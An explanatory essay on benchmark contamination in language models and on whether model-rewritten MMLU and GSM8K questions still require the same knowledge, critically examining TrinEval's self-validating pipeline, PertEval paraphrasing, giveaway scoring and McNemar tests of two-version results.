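# Human annotation as a check on model-rewritten test questions: does the rewrite still require the same knowledge?

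## Why test questions are rewritten, and what a rewrite must keep

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from large collections of text, much of it from the web. Researchers use a *benchmark*, a fixed set of questions with known answers, to measure what a model can do. The score is usually the share of questions the model gets right. Many benchmarks are public, so their questions turn up in the text that later models learn from. A model may then do well on a question because that question was in its training text. One common remedy is to have a model rewrite the questions and to test on the new versions. This works only if the new version of a question requires the same knowledge as the old one. Human annotation, in which people answer both versions or rate the rewrite, can check whether it does.

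### A benchmark and how it leaks

MMLU was for years one of the most widely used benchmarks. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, with 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options and a key that records which one is right. One mathematics question asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100, and offers 75, 76, 22 and 23. The answer is 76, but people who subtract 25 from 100 and forget to count the first number will choose 75. Random guessing scores about 25%. The largest version of GPT-3, the best-known model at the time, scored 43.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues put expert performance at about 89.8%, based partly on what they call an educated guess. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), top models later scored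 so similarly on MMLU that other researchers built a harder successor, MMLU-Pro.

Students collected the MMLU questions by hand from free online sources, such as practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Much of the material was therefore on the web before the benchmark existed.

*Contamination* is the presence of test questions, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, list four ways it can happen. A web crawler can collect the benchmark's own files. It can also collect blog posts, teaching materials and worked solutions that keep the structure of a question. Developers often train a model further on example questions and answers, which may resemble those in the benchmark. Finally, someone can add the test questions deliberately to raise the model's score. Reddy and Karmakar also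 searched the web for 513 MMLU questions and flagged 13.8% of them, counting a question only if the search results overlapped substantially with its wording and contained the correct answer verbatim. This result describes what is on the web and is only indirect evidence about any particular model. For Meta's Llama 2, *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) reports significant contamination in over 16% of MMLU.

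Most developers do not publish their training data, so direct evidence is scarce. Olmo 3 is an exception. For *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched all of its later-stage training data and a 1% sample of the rest. They found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles. (The Olmo team has since fixed this.) They also found at least one reworded equivalent for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. Standard filters mostly look for shared strings of text, and no single method removed more than 6.5% of the reworded copies.

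In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI explains why it stopped reporting scores on a programming benchmark that it had curated. Every frontier model it probed could reproduce details of some problem statements or human-written fixes. OpenAI compares this to giving the problems and solutions before an exam to students, who may not memorize the answers but will do better than students who never saw them.

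### Recalling a question and knowing the answer

Two models might both correctly answer the question about the list from 25 to 100, but in different ways. One might be able to count an inclusive range, 100 − 25 + 1, and would do equally well on a list from 31 to 90. The other might have stored the question's wording with the letter B, and would be unable to work out the answer if the numbers changed. Their scores on the published item would be identical. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Could Be Rote Learners*, call these two cases genuine capability and rote memorization. Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, make much the same distinction between exam-oriented competence and principled understanding.

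A model can evidently memorize a test question without knowing the answer. Xu and colleagues gave three open models the text of MMLU questions and checked whether they could reproduce the options exactly. The models did so for 6.5% to 7.0% of the questions, and their accuracy on those questions was on average 47.2% *lower* than on the rest. This is less surprising than it seems, because the procedure detects memory of the options, not memory of which option is correct.

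Nor is the line always sharp. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, deliberately trained four models on the published wording of a hundred arithmetic questions. Accuracy on that wording rose by 25 points relative to questions they had not leaked. On paraphrases that the models had never seen, it rose by 19. Did the models learn some arithmetic, or did they form a looser memory of each question that survives a change of words? The scores alone cannot settle it. For anyone who hopes to strip out memorization by rewording, the result is sobering: comparing originals with paraphrases would have shown about 6 of the 25 points. (The estimate of the hidden share is 76%, with a wide interval, from 50% to 113%.)

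### Why not just write new questions?

Leaked test questions are rewritten rather than replaced mostly because new ones are expensive. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, cite more than $120,000 for the 448 expert-written questions of GPQA, a science benchmark, and a $500,000 budget for the questions of another benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam. The GPQA figure comes to roughly $270 a question. At that rate, replacing the 14,079 questions in MMLU's test set would cost about $3.8 million. The elementary-school questions would surely cost less, but the estimate gives the scale. New questions also leak once people copy them into repositories, forums and derived datasets.

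The old questions are also valuable because someone who knew the subject chose what to ask, worked out the answer and wrote plausible wrong options. Sun and colleagues regard sets like MMLU as high-quality samples of their fields and would rather update them than retire them. A model can update thousands of questions automatically and keep the original answer key.

The more a rewrite changes a question, the less likely a model is to benefit from having memorized the original, but the less likely the question is to still ask the same thing. Sun and colleagues set two requirements for an updated benchmark. The first is fidelity, which means that a model that has never seen the originals should get the same questions right and wrong on both versions. The second is contamination resistance, which means that training on the originals should give a model no advantage on the updated versions. Leaving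 every question unchanged gives perfect fidelity but no contamination resistance. Replacing an arithmetic test with a history test might give excellent resistance, but the new test would no longer measure arithmetic. They tried 20 ways of updating benchmarks, on 10 models and 5 benchmarks, and none did well on both requirements.

### The knowledge requirement

The *original* is the question as first published, and the *rewrite* is the reformulated version. The rewrite must keep the original's *knowledge requirement*, which is the set of facts and reasoning steps that a test-taker must bring to the question to answer it correctly. A rewrite that does this is *knowledge-preserving*, even if the wording and format change completely.

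A rewrite can fail by losing information. Suppose the original question is "At an air pressure of 0.7 atmospheres, at about what temperature does water boil?", with the options 80, 90, 100 and 110 °C. The correct answer is 90 °C. If the rewrite drops the pressure and becomes "At about what temperature does water boil?", someone who knows the physics will pick 100 and be marked wrong, while someone who memorized the original answer will pick 90 and be marked right. The rewritten question then rewards memorization, which the test was supposed to screen out.

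An *added hint* does the reverse. The original question asks which of Venus, Mars, Mercury and Earth has the shortest year. The rewrite asks which planet, being the closest to the Sun, has the shortest year. To answer the original, the test-taker had to know or work out that planets nearer the Sun take less time to orbit it. The rewrite supplies that step, so the test-taker only needs to know which planet is closest to the Sun.

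The third failure is a *shift to different knowledge*. For example, "What is the currency of Japan?" becomes "What is the currency of the country that hosted the 1998 Winter Olympics?" The options and the correct answer, the yen, are the same, and the rewrite is no easier and leaves out no necessary information. But someone who knows Japan's currency and not where those Olympics were held may now get it wrong.

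That example is close to actual practice. Reddy and Karmakar had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrite 100 MMLU questions in two ways. One was a paraphrase that they said had an "identical knowledge requirement". The other replaced the names of key things with descriptions based on an associated property or event. Average accuracy over six models fell from 61.5% on the originals to 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions, which they read as evidence that models rely on familiar wording. They may be right, but an indirect description can also require an extra fact, as the Olympics question does, and a model that lacks the fact will lose points even if it hasn't memorized anything. Reddy and Karmakar report no check of whether the rewrites still required the same knowledge.

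Other researchers define an acceptable rewrite slightly differently. Xu and colleagues require that it omit no critical information and add no extra cues. *RePro* (2026), on mathematics problems, lists missing or ambiguous information, contradictory conditions, and wrong reference answers as faults. Contradictory conditions and wrong reference answers do more than change what a question requires, since no amount of knowledge will get such a question right. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Task, Different Statement*, call a rewrite legal if it keeps the meaning, the constraints and goal, and the form and content of the correct answer, and reveals none of the answer. Their rules allow a rewrite to state a problem's intermediate goals, which can be an added hint by the definition used here, because finding those goals may be part of the reasoning the original required.

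A rewrite can require the same knowledge as the original and still change a model's score. Zhang and colleagues found accuracies between 43.7% and 63.6% for eight models on a set of original problems. When they chose the legal version of each problem after seeing which ones a model could solve, accuracy rose to between 80.0% and 86.4%. Choosing this way always inflates scores, but giving the models extra attempts at the original problems raised accuracy much less. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that models also get paraphrases right after failing the original, which is hard to explain by memory of the original wording. A changed score therefore does not show that a rewrite is faulty or that the model had memorized the original.

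### Two different overstatements

A model can have any of three jobs in a rewriting pipeline. The *rewriter* produces the rewrite, the *validator* approves or rejects it, and the *test-taker* answers it. Zhang and colleagues use GPT-4o as the validator, which compares each rewrite with its original, and eight other models as test-takers. In TrinEval, the method of Xu and colleagues, the same model writes and approves each rewrite.

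This makes it easy to confuse two complaints. One is that a benchmark score overstates what the test-taker knows, because some of the right answers come from memory of the questions. The other is that a model-based check overstates how well the rewrites preserve the knowledge requirement, because a model that has seen the original may approve or answer a rewrite that no longer contains the necessary information. Either problem can occur without the other, since a model that has never seen MMLU can still approve faulty rewrites, and a score can be badly inflated even when the rewrites are flawless.

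Correcting the score depends on the rewrites, though. Opoku and Banahene write this as Δ = τ + b, where Δ is the observed gap between a model's accuracy on originals and on rewrites, τ is the part due to earlier exposure, and b is the gap the same model would have shown without exposure. Only Δ is observable. Suppose a model gets 80% of the originals right and 70% of the rewrites. If the rewrites are sound and no harder, ten points of the original score came from exposure. But if one rewrite in eight has lost something essential, and the model fails all of those, the same ten-point gap appears without any memorization. Hints added in a rewrite shrink the gap and can hide real contamination.

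The second term can be large. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) tested models on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model chooses the most plausible ending for a short passage. The base models used as a clean reference scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases than on the originals, as large a gap as in models deliberately trained on the test. The paraphrasing had made the items harder for all the models, and without the clean models for comparison, the audit would have reported widespread contamination.

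Human annotation addresses the overstated check, and it helps with the overstated score only by doing so. Annotators cannot supply b because, as Opoku and Banahene point out, human ratings of difficulty put no bound on how much accuracy a particular model will lose. But they can notice that the rewritten question about boiling water no longer gives the air pressure. Xu and colleagues first had models answer both versions, then brought in annotators to catch changes like this, because the models had trained on the benchmark and already "know" the original content.

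## How a model rewrites a question and approves its own rewrite

In Xu and colleagues' TrinEval, a model breaks a question into three labelled pieces, together called a *triplet*, and test-takers answer from the triplet instead of the question. The *entity* is what the question is about, the *attribute* is what the question asks about the entity, and the *context* is any further condition that affects the answer. The context can be empty.

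The format goes back to an experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li, who trained models on invented biographies. They found that it matters whether a model stores a person's details by the person's name or by the order in which a text mentions them. Xu and colleagues infer that a model that has really learned a fact should be able to retrieve it when given the entity's name and asked for the attribute. A model that has only memorized a sentence should have more trouble, because the question no longer contains that sentence.

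### One question, step by step

The paper's worked example is a high school computer science question from MMLU. It asks what a subroutine's activation record frame usually does *not* contain in a stack-based programming language. The options are the values of local variables, a heap area, the return address, and the stack pointer for the calling record. An activation record is a block of memory set aside each time a program calls a subroutine. It holds the subroutine's local variables, the address where the program resumes afterwards, and a pointer to the caller's block. The heap is a separate region for data that may outlast the call, so the heap area is the right answer.

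The model first extracts the triplet. Here the entity is "subroutine's activation record frame", the attribute is "usually NOT represented", and the context is "for a stack-based programming language".

The same model then gets a new prompt and judges the triplet. It checks whether the triplet contains the information the question supplied, whether the answer follows from the triplet without the question, and whether the triplet contains the answer itself or anything unnecessary. It writes out its reasoning and finishes with a single yes or no. If the verdict is yes, the triplet becomes the rewrite.

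Suppose the extraction had lost the word "NOT". Every option except the heap area would then fit, three of the four. The model should answer no and explain what is missing. It then extracts a new triplet, with the rejected triplet and its own criticism in the prompt, and judges the new one the same way. If the second verdict is also no, the procedure discards the question.

The test-taker receives the triplet and the four original options, unchanged. For open models, Xu and colleagues read off the probability that the model gives to the correct letter:

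capability score = p(correct letter | triplet, options)

The bar means "given". A model that gives the letter B a probability of 0.9 scores 0.9 on the activation record question, where ordinary scoring would just mark it right.

This is a modest change of wording. In Xu and colleagues' own example, three phrases from the question survive intact in a new order and the options are unchanged, although they describe the original sequence of words as completely destroyed. They do have some evidence that the change makes a difference, since three open models predicted the text of the options less well from the triplet than from the original question, even when the prompt also contained the benchmark's name and neighbouring questions. But an unfamiliar format might have this effect on its own, so the result doesn't show how much the triplet reduces the effect of memorization.

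### What the model receives at each step

Xu and colleagues print their prompts in full, which makes it possible to list what is in front of the model each time.

| | First extraction | Validation | Second extraction | Answering the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Options | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Correct answer | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Triplet | no | yes | yes, the rejected one | yes |
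| Written criticism | no | no | yes | no |

The rewriter has the correct answer for a good reason. To decide what a question needs, it helps to know where the question leads. If the original asks for the boiling point of water at 0.7 atmospheres and the answer is 90 °C, a rewriter that has the answer can work out that the pressure matters. The obvious danger is that the answer will leak into the rewrite, and Xu and colleagues guard against this with two rules. The rewriter must take its phrases word for word from the question, and it must never use anything from the options. The first rule would block the hint about the planet closest to the Sun, since the original question never mentioned distance from the Sun. (It is looser in the retry prompt, where the attribute and context need only contain *information* from the question.)

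Neither rule stops the rewriter from making a question easier by leaving things out. Imagine a medical question that describes a patient with twelve findings, three of which point to the diagnosis while the rest are normal or misleading. The original partly tests whether someone can pick out those three. A rewriter that already has the diagnosis, and is told to keep what is necessary for reaching it, will tend to keep only those three. The rewrite then uses only words from the original and omits no relevant fact, but it no longer requires the reader to sort the findings. The validator will probably approve it, because one of its jobs is to reject unnecessary information. Zhang and colleagues avoid giving this kind of help by withholding the answer from the rewriter.

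The validator has the opposite problem. It is supposed to judge whether the triplet would be enough for someone who doesn't have the original, but its prompt includes the original. This lets it compare the two texts and notice an omission. But if the triplet for the boiling water question omits the pressure, the validator's prompt still contains "0.7 atmospheres" in the question and "90 °C" in the answer. With both available, it doesn't have to derive 90 °C from the triplet. It only has to agree that the triplet could reasonably lead to that answer.

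Xu and colleagues also tell the validator to assume that it has enough background knowledge of the subject and can solve the question. Without this instruction, it might reject every rewrite that doesn't explain the physics the test-taker is supposed to know. But a validator can mistake a missing condition for background knowledge. For example, an expert knows how the boiling point varies with pressure, but if the rewrite leaves out the pressure, the expert can't tell which pressure was intended.

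The printed prompt also sets a lower standard than the body of the paper describes. According to the body, the validator checks that the triplet contains *all* necessary information, but the prompt's opening instruction and final verdict ask only whether it contains *most* of it. One of the intermediate checks is stricter, so the instructions are inconsistent, but the yes or no that determines whether the question passes is based on "most". A triplet that mentions water, boiling and temperature has most of the information in the boiling water question, but is useless without the pressure.

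The validator also doesn't see the answer options. It has to judge whether the answer follows from the triplet, but many multiple-choice questions have no single answer without their options. In the activation record question, "usually NOT represented" doesn't lead specifically to the heap area, because many other things are also not in an activation record. Read literally, the check should reject this good rewrite. The rewrite can pass only if the validator, which sees the answer, accepts it for being *consistent* with the triplet, and a validator that does this will also approve incomplete triplets. Without the options, it also can't detect when a dropped word has made a second option correct.

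When people later inspected a sample of approved rewrites, they found that Qwen, Alibaba's model, had occasionally dropped background information from long questions and entered "N/A" as the context. Qwen had also approved those rewrites itself.

When one model does both the extraction and the validation, a misreading that spoils the first can easily recur in the second. If the model dismisses a condition as irrelevant detail during extraction, it has no particular reason to notice the mistake during validation. The retry adds to the risk. Suppose that the validator wrongly approves one flawed rewrite in ten, and that for some question the rewriter produces a flawed triplet every time. A flawed rewrite is then accepted 10% of the time with one attempt and 19% of the time with two (1 − 0.9²), if the two judgements are independent. In practice, the model writes the second triplet to meet the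 validator's objections, which should produce better rewrites but may also produce bad ones that are more likely to pass.

Several of these weaknesses are avoidable. Zhang and colleagues run a rule-based screen for missing numbers, changed units and inserted answers before any model judges the rewrite. This kind of screen would have caught the lost 0.7. In *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026), which deals with rewritten programming problems, a model grades each draft from 0 to 5 on four separate criteria, including completeness (whether the draft contains everything needed to solve the problem) and faithfulness (whether the task is exactly the same). A draft needs at least 4 for completeness and 5 for faithfulness, so a high mark on one cannot make up for a low mark on the other. TrinEval uses a single yes-or-no judgement for both completeness and brevity, although adding text helps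 completeness and hurts brevity.

A different model, or people, can also do the checking. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) describes a test of models as graders that uses small edits to scientific sentences. A model from one family makes the edits and a model from another family verifies them. Human annotators provide the final labels used to score the graders, because labels from any model would turn the result into "a measurement of agreement between two models". The same worry applies to TrinEval, except that there a single model both rewrites the question and approves the rewrite.

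### How many questions survive

Xu and colleagues ran the procedure on 14,006 deduplicated MMLU questions with four models. Most of the questions did not pass with any of the models.

| Model that rewrote and approved | Questions that survived | Share of 14,006 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen (2024) | 4,343 | 31.0% |
| GPT-4o | 4,645 | 33.2% |
| Qwen3 (2026) | 5,905 | 42.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6,115 | 43.7% |

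The number of triplets a model accepts is not reliable evidence of how strictly it validates or how well it rewrites. The counts are higher for Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, but Qwen3, for example, may have extracted better triplets than its predecessor or judged them more leniently, and either would raise the count. A strict validator can also apply the wrong criteria. If it rejects good triplets because the answer doesn't follow without the options, it can discard thousands of sound rewrites and still keep some that have lost a condition.

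The results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems, fit that suspicion: 1,282 of 1,319 questions (97%) were kept. These problems have no answer options, and the answer can be calculated from the text, so the validator can follow its prompt exactly. Many MMLU questions begin with "which of the following", and some contain little else. I suspect this difference explains much of the gap, though arithmetic problems may also be easier to break down. They may also change less when rewritten, because nearly every number is necessary and has to go into the triplet.

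The discarded questions also affect what anyone can conclude about MMLU as a whole, even if every surviving rewrite is flawless.

### Paraphrasing one sentence at a time

An older method gives the rewriting model far less information. Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *PertEval*, split a question into sentences and had a model paraphrase them one by one. The model receives each sentence along with the original sentences before it, which help it identify what "it" or "the patient" refers to. It does not receive later sentences, the options or the answer. A program then joins the new sentences in the original order.

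A number in the prompt sets how far the paraphrase should depart from the original. At 1.0 the two are identical, and at 0.8 they differ in individual words. At 0.4 the model may rephrase the sentence entirely, and at 0.2 it may add misleading statements. Li and colleagues used 0.6 throughout, where the sentence structure should change as well as the words.

The paper's example is a college mathematics question about a linear map T of the plane that sends (1, 2) to (2, 3) and (−1, 2) to (2, −3). The question asks where T sends (2, 1). The original introduces T in symbols, as T: R² → R², while the paraphrase calls it the linear transformation from R² to R². The other changes are about as small. The coordinates are the same, and the answer is still (1, 6), because (2, 1) is 1.25 times the first point minus 0.75 times the second. The paraphrase clearly requires the same knowledge, but it may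 not be different enough to stop a model that had memorized the original from answering from memory.

This design makes some of TrinEval's failures less likely. The procedure writes one new sentence for each original sentence, so it cannot drop a whole sentence of background. A rewriter that doesn't have the answer also cannot select the evidence that points to it, but it has less information for deciding which words it can safely change. For example, in a physics question about a car driving round a circular track at constant speed, it might replace "speed" with "velocity". That would make the description false, because velocity includes direction and the car's direction is always changing. A rewriter that knew the answer involved acceleration might have kept "speed".

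PertEval's paraphrasing algorithm has no validator, so it keeps every paraphrase. Li and colleagues checked the quality afterwards, partly by having people rate a sample. They also varied the format of the questions, for instance by reversing the order of the options or relabelling A to D as U to X, whereas TrinEval doesn't change the options.

### Scoring how much a question gives away

Majurski and Matuszek (2026), in *Query Disambiguation via Answer-Free Context*, rewrite questions to make them clearer and treat memorization as a side issue. They use chemistry and biology questions from Humanity's Last Exam, along with several older question sets. Their rewriter receives the question, the correct answer and a background passage from which another model call has removed the answer. Its instructions are to fill in background and state hidden assumptions without including the answer or anything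 that would give it away.

Rewriting a question can add hints to the answer, so the pipeline filters for them. A judge model gives the original and the rewrite each a *giveaway score* from 1 (the information required for the answer is absent from the question) to 10 (it is present). The pipeline discards the rewrite if it scores higher than the original. Comparing the two scores makes sense because some originals already give a good deal away, and the rewrite shouldn't be rejected for hints it didn't add.

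The judge also rates how similar the two questions are. The rewriter has to answer its own new question, and the judge compares that answer with the official one to detect a change of topic. This check is weak because the rewriter received the official answer at the start and can repeat it. The judge is gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI that also served as one of the three rewriters and removed the answers from the background passages.

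One of their examples contains a hint that the giveaway score can miss. The original question, from a reading comprehension set, asks what kind of lasers use zinc sulfide crystals. The background passage lists uses of various zinc compounds and mentions lasers only in passing. The rewrite asks in which portion of the electromagnetic spectrum such lasers generally operate. Neither the original question nor the passage mentions the spectrum, so the rewriter most likely got the idea from the answer (presumably "mid-infrared"). A judge could fairly give the rewrite a low giveaway score because it doesn't state the answer, but it does reveal what sort of answer to give. Someone who would reasonably have answered "solid-state lasers" to the original question now knows to name a wavelength range.

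The rewrite is probably both a hint and a repair. The original question was ambiguous, and a test that marks "solid-state" wrong does not measure knowledge of lasers very well. But the two questions require different things of a test-taker, and a scale for how much of the answer appears in the question cannot capture that difference. Majurski and Matuszek describe the filtered benchmark as "strictly more difficult" from the judge's perspective, yet gpt-5-mini's accuracy rose from 14% on the originals to 37% on the rewrites, which they attribute to clearer questions. They also write that replacing some of the model judges with people would strengthen the findings.

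## Why a model's correct answers do not show that a rewrite is sound

The obvious way to check a set of rewrites is a *two-version test*, in which a model answers the original and the rewrite of each question and the researchers compare the two results. If a rewrite has lost information, the model should fail it after getting the original right, while an added hint may let the model answer a rewrite correctly after failing the original. Xu and colleagues ran this test on TrinEval's rewrites, and until they added human annotators in May 2026, it was their main evidence that the rewrites preserve knowledge.

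### The results for Qwen and GPT-4o

Qwen and GPT-4o each rewrote questions, approved their own rewrites, and answered both the original and rewritten versions. Qwen did this for 4,343 questions and GPT-4o for 4,645.

| | Qwen | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both versions | 3,734 (90.3%) | 3,986 (90.4%) |
| Right only in the original | 121 (2.9%) | 226 (5.1%) |
| Right only in the rewrite | 278 (6.7%) | 197 (4.5%) |
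| Wrong in both versions | 210 | 236 |

Xu and colleagues leave the bottom row out of the percentages because they count only questions that the model answered correctly in at least one version. They take the small numbers in the second row as a sign that the rewrites omit nothing essential. They describe the numbers in the third row as "comparable in general" to those in the second, and infer that the rewrites add nothing that would inflate a score.

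That is a fair description of GPT-4o's results. For Qwen, 278 is more than twice 121.

McNemar's test is the standard test of whether a gap like this could be due to chance. It ignores questions with the same result in both versions, since they give no information about which version is easier. That leaves 399 questions that Qwen answered correctly in only one version. If the two versions were equally hard, each of these questions would be equally likely to have its correct answer in either version. The expected count for each version would then be 199.5, with a standard deviation of about 10. Qwen's 278 is nearly eight standard deviations above that.

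The test statistic is the square of that number of standard deviations. With b for the questions right only in the original and c for those right only in the rewrite, it simplifies to:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Qwen: (121 − 278)² / (121 + 278) = 24,649 / 399 ≈ 61.8

GPT-4o: (226 − 197)² / (226 + 197) = 841 / 423 ≈ 2.0

If the original and rewritten questions are equally hard, the statistic exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. GPT-4o's value was 2.0, and a value at least that high comes up about one time in six, so its small gap could easily be noise. Qwen's value was 61.8, which would come up far less than once in a trillion times. Qwen did reliably better on its own rewrites, with 92.4% right against 88.8% on the originals.

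GPT-4o's result offers limited reassurance, because McNemar's test detects only an imbalance between answers that changed from right to wrong and answers that changed from wrong to right. If 150 rewrites had lost information and another 150 had gained hints, the two kinds of fault could cancel out and leave a statistic near zero. GPT-4o's result changed on 423 questions, about 9% of the total, which is enough to include many faults of both kinds. But models also change their answers when the question stays the same. When Sun and colleagues put irrelevant text, such as a meaningless web link, in front of MMLU questions, ten smaller models changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right on an average of 5% of them. Judging whether 9% is high for GPT-4o would require its own results on a similarly trivial change.

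### Why Qwen might do better on its own rewrites

Added hints are one possible explanation, since Qwen had the correct answer in its prompt when it wrote the rewrites. Another is that Qwen also chose which rewrites to keep. If some triplets are clearer to Qwen than others, for reasons unrelated to whether they are complete, it will mostly approve the clearer ones. The originals were not selected this way, so the rewrites would have a small advantage even if none contained a hint.

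The format of a rewrite could also explain a model's correct answers. Li and colleagues measured how changing a question's layout, but not its content, affected the accuracy of six models. Putting the options before the question lowered accuracy by 16 points on average. Adding a closing parenthesis to each option letter lowered the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small model, by 28 points but raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's by about one point. Relabelling the options from A–D to U–X raised Mistral-7B's accuracy by 8 points, so a model can evidently gain from a change of format alone.

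Researchers partly understand why order matters. According to *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026), most current language models process text from left to right, so if the options come before the background passage, the model encodes them without any information from the passage and has to match the two at the end. Models that process text in both directions show almost no difference between the two orders. TrinEval avoids this problem by keeping the options at the end in both versions, but it moves the entity to the front and the conditions to the back. It also turns a paragraph into a short labelled list, which may simply be easier for Qwen to process.

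GPT-4o did no better with the same format. This is only weak evidence against the format explanation, because the models in Li and colleagues' experiment responded very differently to a parenthesis.

Having each model answer the other's rewrites would be easy and could help separate the two explanations. If Qwen also does better on GPT-4o's triplets than on the originals, the format is the likely cause. If GPT-4o does better on Qwen's triplets than on the originals, Qwen's triplets probably make the questions easier. Someone could also read the 278 questions.

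### How a model can answer a question with a piece missing

Qwen's imbalance is at least visible in the counts. The more serious problem is in the top row of the table, the 3,734 and 3,986 questions that the models answered correctly in both versions. A model can answer a rewrite correctly even when the rewrite has lost something essential, and a two-version test then counts the faulty rewrite as a good one.

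The model may recognize the original question from what remains in the rewrite. If the rewritten boiling water question omits the pressure, a model that has memorized the MMLU item may need only the words "water" and "boil" and the four temperatures to answer 90 °C.

Sun and colleagues used a test of this kind of recall to screen models for contamination. They hid one of the wrong options and asked the model to supply it from the question and the remaining options. Knowledge of the subject is little help, since a question could have many wrong options. They then measured how closely the model's wording matched the hidden option, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from the same developer as the Qwen model in TrinEval, scored 0.41 on MMLU and 0.67 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The other 13 models scored between 0.02 and 0.20 on MMLU.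 Some wrong options are easy to guess from the pattern of the rest, so a low score is only weak evidence of recall. Some models can apparently reconstruct the rest of a question from part of it, but most of the models in this sample did not do so often.

Song and colleagues tried something closer to a faulty rewriting pipeline. They had a model damage 100 multiple-choice questions by deleting some of the useful information, rewording the rest and inserting irrelevant material. A second copy of the same model then answered from the damaged version alone. For comparison, the model also answered from a version that the first copy had passed on as completely as it could. Twelve models did this, giving 1,200 answers in each condition. They got 537 right from the full versions and 499 from a single damaged version. Of the 537, they still got 387 (72%) right after the damage.

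When a model was instructed to remove useful information from the questions, average accuracy fell by only about three points, from 44.8% to 41.6%. Someone who compared only the overall scores might conclude that the questions were still mostly intact. It is unclear how much of the remaining accuracy comes from memory, since the deletions may have been mild and the answer options may have helped.

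Song and colleagues rely more on the results of merging several damaged versions of the same question. With eight merged versions, ten of the twelve models did better than with the full version. They think the fragments together triggered memories of the benchmark. This is weak evidence, because eight versions with different deletions may together contain the whole question, and eight rewordings may also make it clearer. One model scored 0% in five of the nine damaged conditions and 54% in another, which looks more like a technical failure than evidence about memory.

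A model can also use the options to work out what is missing from a question. Suppose the activation record question has lost the word "NOT", so that three of its four options fit. A test-taker who knows the subject will notice this, guess that the question was meant to ask for the exception, and choose the heap area. A model can do this with knowledge of computing, without having memorized the answer. But the rewrite is still broken, because it now tests whether someone can guess what the examiner meant.

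Researchers measure the extreme case by showing a model only the options, without the question. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes such a test on legal questions with options in Ukrainian. The questions had already passed a screen against one model, but some other models still did better than the 25% expected from guessing, and two of the models were 18 points apart. Five different phrasings of the prompt changed any one model's accuracy by only 3 to 6 points, so wording does not explain the gap between models. Screening a benchmark against one model may therefore not prevent others from guessing answers from the options.

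Not every model can do this. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models on Discipline Knowledge Acquisition*, removed the questions from a benchmark of 20,477 items from Chinese exams. Six models with 6 to 7 billion parameters scored between 24% and 31% in every subject group and at every level of education, close to guessing. But these models were small and were given no part of the question. A TrinEval rewrite that has lost one condition still includes most of the question and all four original options.

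Researchers could instead omit the answer options, as *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) does in a version of MMLU-Pro where models write their own answers. This would prevent a model from using the options to make up for a flawed rewrite, but it would also rule out the many MMLU questions that make no sense without their options.

Finally, the rewriter, validator and test-taker can share an assumption that hides a mistake in the rewrite. A test might include the question "In the United States, at what age may a person legally buy alcohol?", with the options 16, 18, 20 and 21. A model that assumes an American setting by default could drop the country as redundant. The same model would then approve the rewrite as validator and answer 21 as test-taker, although someone in Britain would reasonably answer 18.

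Using a different model as the test-taker would help only if that model makes different assumptions. In the alcohol example, a second model that learned from much the same English-language web would probably assume the United States too. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* is, as its title suggests, about this weakness in using models to check other models.

### Does it help to use a strong model?

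Xu and colleagues chose strong commercial models for the two-version test because, they argue, such models limit interference from memorization, so the results reflect what the models know. This argument has some merit. A weak model that gets a hard question right may well be repeating a memorized answer letter, whereas a model that understands how pressure affects boiling would have got the answer without having memorized it.

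But this argument is about why a model gets the *original* right, and the test is meant to find faults in the *rewrite*. A knowledgeable model is poorly suited to that, because the more it knows about a subject and its exam questions, the less of the question it needs in order to answer correctly. For example, only a model that understands activation records can fill in the missing "NOT".

Strong models can also be contaminated. OpenAI found that every frontier model it probed could reproduce some details of its programming benchmark. Xu and colleagues' memorization score requires the probability that a model gives to each successive word. They calculated it only for open models, because these probabilities are not fully available for commercial ones. They therefore did not measure memorization in this way for the models whose correct answers are used to support the rewrites.

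In the same part of the paper, Xu and colleagues give the opposite argument as their reason for adding people. They concede that the commercial models "might still be able to answer the MCQs [multiple-choice questions] without sufficient knowledge", because the models have trained on these datasets. This is the better argument. If it is right, the correct answers that both models gave to both versions of 90% of the questions cannot establish that the rewrites are sound, and the human answers to both versions do more than confirm a settled result.

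### Questions that every model gets right

For PertEval, the sentence-by-sentence paraphrasing method, Li and colleagues tried to make the two-version test more reliable by choosing the questions more carefully. They reasoned that a harmless change of wording should not affect a model's answer to a question it has truly mastered. Since mastery can't be observed directly, they used questions that every model in a group answered correctly as a substitute. They rewrote these questions and had GPT-4 Turbo answer both versions. If its accuracy did not change significantly, they considered the rewriting method knowledge-preserving.

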